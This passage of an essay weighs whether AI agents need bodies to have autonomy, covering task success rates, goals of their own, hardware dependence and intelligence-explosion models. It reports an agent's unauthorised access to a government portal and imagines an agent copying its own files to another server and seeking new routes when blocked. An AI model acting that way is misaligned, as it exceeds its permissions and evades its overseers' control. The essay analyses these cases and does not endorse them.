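In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam interprets the same kind of data much less favourably. He calculates that if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, agents can manage real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while results on METR's tasks suggest hours. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster, but this explains only part of the gap, which Naam puts at more than thirtyfold.

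OpenAI's figures and Naam's are compatible. Doubling the length of a task only lowered the success rate from 46% to 35%, so the curve is quite flat. If it has the same shape for shorter tasks, the formula above gives an 80% success rate for tasks of about 17 minutes. The agents can therefore finish many long tasks but fail at a fair number of short ones. This makes them very useful to a researcher who can check the result and try again, but much less useful for unattended work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each task would finish five in a row only about 3% of the time.

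Agents are also weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. At OpenAI, the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights.

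An agent on a server can encounter the consequences of designing a test badly, which are wasted computing and misleading scores. So even if judgement comes from living with the consequences of one's decisions, as someone who thinks intelligence needs a body might argue, it may not require a body.

### Goals of its own

An agent that works alone for days may still be pursuing only someone else's goal. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people at OpenAI continue to set research priorities, and agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. Doing more of this planning would increase the agents' task autonomy, but they would still be pursuing the company's aim of building better models.

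Subgoals are weak evidence of goal autonomy for the same reason. An agent may choose them itself, but it has no reason to continue with them if the user cancels the request.

Agents can also exceed their instructions. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, an effect on the outside world that nobody had asked for. Such behaviour shows that people's control over an agent is imperfect, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent has a goal of its own. An agent can break rules while pursuing a goal someone else gave it, as a taxi driver does when speeding to get a passenger to the airport.

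An aim that stayed the same while the assigned tasks changed would be better evidence. Suppose researchers give an agent a hundred unrelated jobs, such as booking flights and correcting spreadsheets, and during most of them it also tries to copy its own files to another server. If it does this even when the copying slows the job down and lowers its score, the jobs can't explain the copying. The researchers could then block the route it normally uses. If the agent looked for another route instead of repeating the failed command, that would suggest it had a goal rather than a habit. The researchers would also have to check that nothing in the instructions suggested copying files.

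Even then, the goal would probably have come from training. For a goal to "originate in the system itself", it is reasonable to require that nobody chose it for the system, and that the system keeps or revises it in the light of its own experience. Requiring that it have no outside cause would be too strict, because human hunger would fail that test too. Training could produce a goal that nobody chose by accident. Keeping or revising it through experience is harder for a model with fixed weights, though an agent that keeps notes could write down an aim, adjust it the next day and still be pursuing it days later. Neither condition requires a body, and researchers could test for both on servers. Passing wouldn't satisfy Jaeger, who thinks that only self-maintaining beings have goals of their own.

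### What a running program depends on

Current software has no material self-sufficiency. Here is what server A needs to keep running its language model.

| What the server needs | Who supplies it | What software can do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power stations, grid engineers and fuel suppliers | Use less power for the same work |
| Chips | Chip designers, factories and mines | Help design chips |
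| Cooling and repair | Equipment makers and data-centre technicians | Detect faults and move work to other machines |
| Money and decisions | The operator, its customers and its investors | Do work that customers pay for |

Software can reduce these needs. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped cut the company's cost of serving its models by 20%. This gets more work out of each chip, but it doesn't replace a chip that burns out. OpenAI has also developed its own chip, Jalapeño, but plans to use it alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and other partners, so it still relies on other companies for hardware.

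Large data centres need constant repairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on more than 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant human intervention. But restarting a job on working machines doesn't repair the broken ones, so without technicians the number of working machines would gradually fall.

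Material self-sufficiency is the one kind of autonomy that clearly requires physical machinery, but a robot body would provide very little of it. A humanoid robot might be able to replace a faulty chip, but it couldn't make the replacement, or its own motors and batteries. To make these parts, a system would have to control a large part of an industrial economy, including mines and chip factories. It could do so from a server if those places had enough machines that it could operate remotely.

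Intelligence does not require material self-sufficiency. A physicist on a ventilator depends completely on a power supply and other people, but can still do excellent physics. A software system's dependence on power and people affects how long it could survive without their cooperation. It also gives people a way to stop the system, if they know where it is running and are willing to turn it off.

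### Acting through people

A software-only system doesn't need to generate its own electricity if it can pay for it. Software can send money, sign up for services and hire people to do physical work, and Bostrom thought that even a superintelligence with only a text interface might persuade people to help it. How much such a system could achieve through people depends partly on whether good instructions can make up for their lack of skill.

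Hong and colleagues (2026) tested something like this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of the others completed a full core set of biology tasks, which was not a significant difference.

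The trial suggests that laboratory work requires practical skill that a novice can't quickly get from written advice. This fits what defenders of embodiment say about knowledge that is hard to put into words. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models are also well over a year old, and the result covers only beginners. A system with money could hire experienced technicians, who already have the practical skill and may only need to be told which experiment to run.

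### Could software improve itself to superintelligence?

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design a better one. If every improvement required new chips, the speed of chip production would limit progress. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that progress might accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. They consider a case in which AI systems do all AI software research, such as finding better training methods and writing faster code. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of these systems, which then make the software more efficient again.

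New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on *s*, the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If the number of chips is fixed and effort grows in line with efficiency, each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1−*s*) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *s* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. After ten doublings, the next one takes a quarter as long as the first if *s* = 1.2, and four times as long if *s* = 0.8. Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in algorithms that *s* may well be greater than 1. But that progress came from human researchers who kept getting more chips, so it is an uncertain guide to what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed number.

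A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how much software can gain on unchanged hardware. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, for computing and running costs, to improve an already highly optimised version. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so they would have gained about 4% on that budget. The models tested predate the GPT-6 generation, and newer ones might do better.

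AI companies already show signs of a feedback loop. METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check this properly. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Either way, the study doesn't show what software could do alone, because Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and the company was still adding chips.

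Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made a more basic objection in his essay *Thinkism* (2008). He argued that thinking can't replace experiments, however clever the thinker. Nobody could discover how cells age by reasoning alone, for example, because somebody has to observe real cells, which age at their own pace. The same is true of AI research, where nobody knows whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it. The people who worked on the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

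But an experiment in AI research is usually a computation. An AI system on a server can run it without hands or a laboratory, as long as it has enough chips and time. So when the goal is to improve software, Kelly's objection becomes a question of how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power.

Economists often represent this kind of trade-off with the formula

*Y* = (0.5 *C*^*r* + 0.5 *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*).

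*Y* is the rate of progress, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *r* measures how easily *C* and *L* can replace each other. In this example, *C* and *L* both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. AI systems then increase *L* a millionfold while *C* stays at 1.

| Value of *r* | How easily labour replaces computing | Rate of progress *Y* |
|---|---|---|
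| −1 | With difficulty | 2 |
| −0.5 | | 4 |
| −0.2 | | 24 |
| 0 (in the limit) | | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | Easily | 250,000 |

When *r* = −1, the formula becomes *Y* = 2/(1/*C* + 1/*L*). As *L* grows, 1/*L* shrinks toward zero, so progress can at most double. In the limit *r* = 0, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *L*, so a million times as much labour gives a thousand times as much progress.

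Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used records from four leading AI companies to estimate how easily labour replaces computing. Labour replaced computing easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which accounted for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. No company has ever increased its research labour a millionfold, so even a good estimate from past data might not hold for an increase that large.

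OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. They evidently value the agents' labour highly at present. But computing power could become a tighter constraint as agents remove other obstacles, and OpenAI expects it to.

Better software also lets the same chips do more. The improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun let them train the small model more than 20 times in the time one attempt used to take. If every experiment needed one-twentieth of the computing power, *C* would in effect rise to 20, and the limit on progress with *r* = −1 would rise from 2 to 40. This wouldn't help much if researchers could learn what they needed only from training runs that used all the available chips.

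Self-improvement on fixed hardware would eventually have to end, because a given set of chips can do only a limited amount of computation per hour. This fits Bennett's prediction that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. The limit could still be far above human ability, however. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Present chips may be much less efficient than neurons, but the comparison gives no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level.

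Kelly's objection is stronger outside computing. To learn what a drug does over ten years, a superintelligence would have to wait ten years, just as doctors do. It might choose a better drug to test and learn more from each patient's records, but people or robots would still have to give out the pills and take the blood samples. Superintelligent software could therefore be much better at medical research than any human and still take years to cure a disease.
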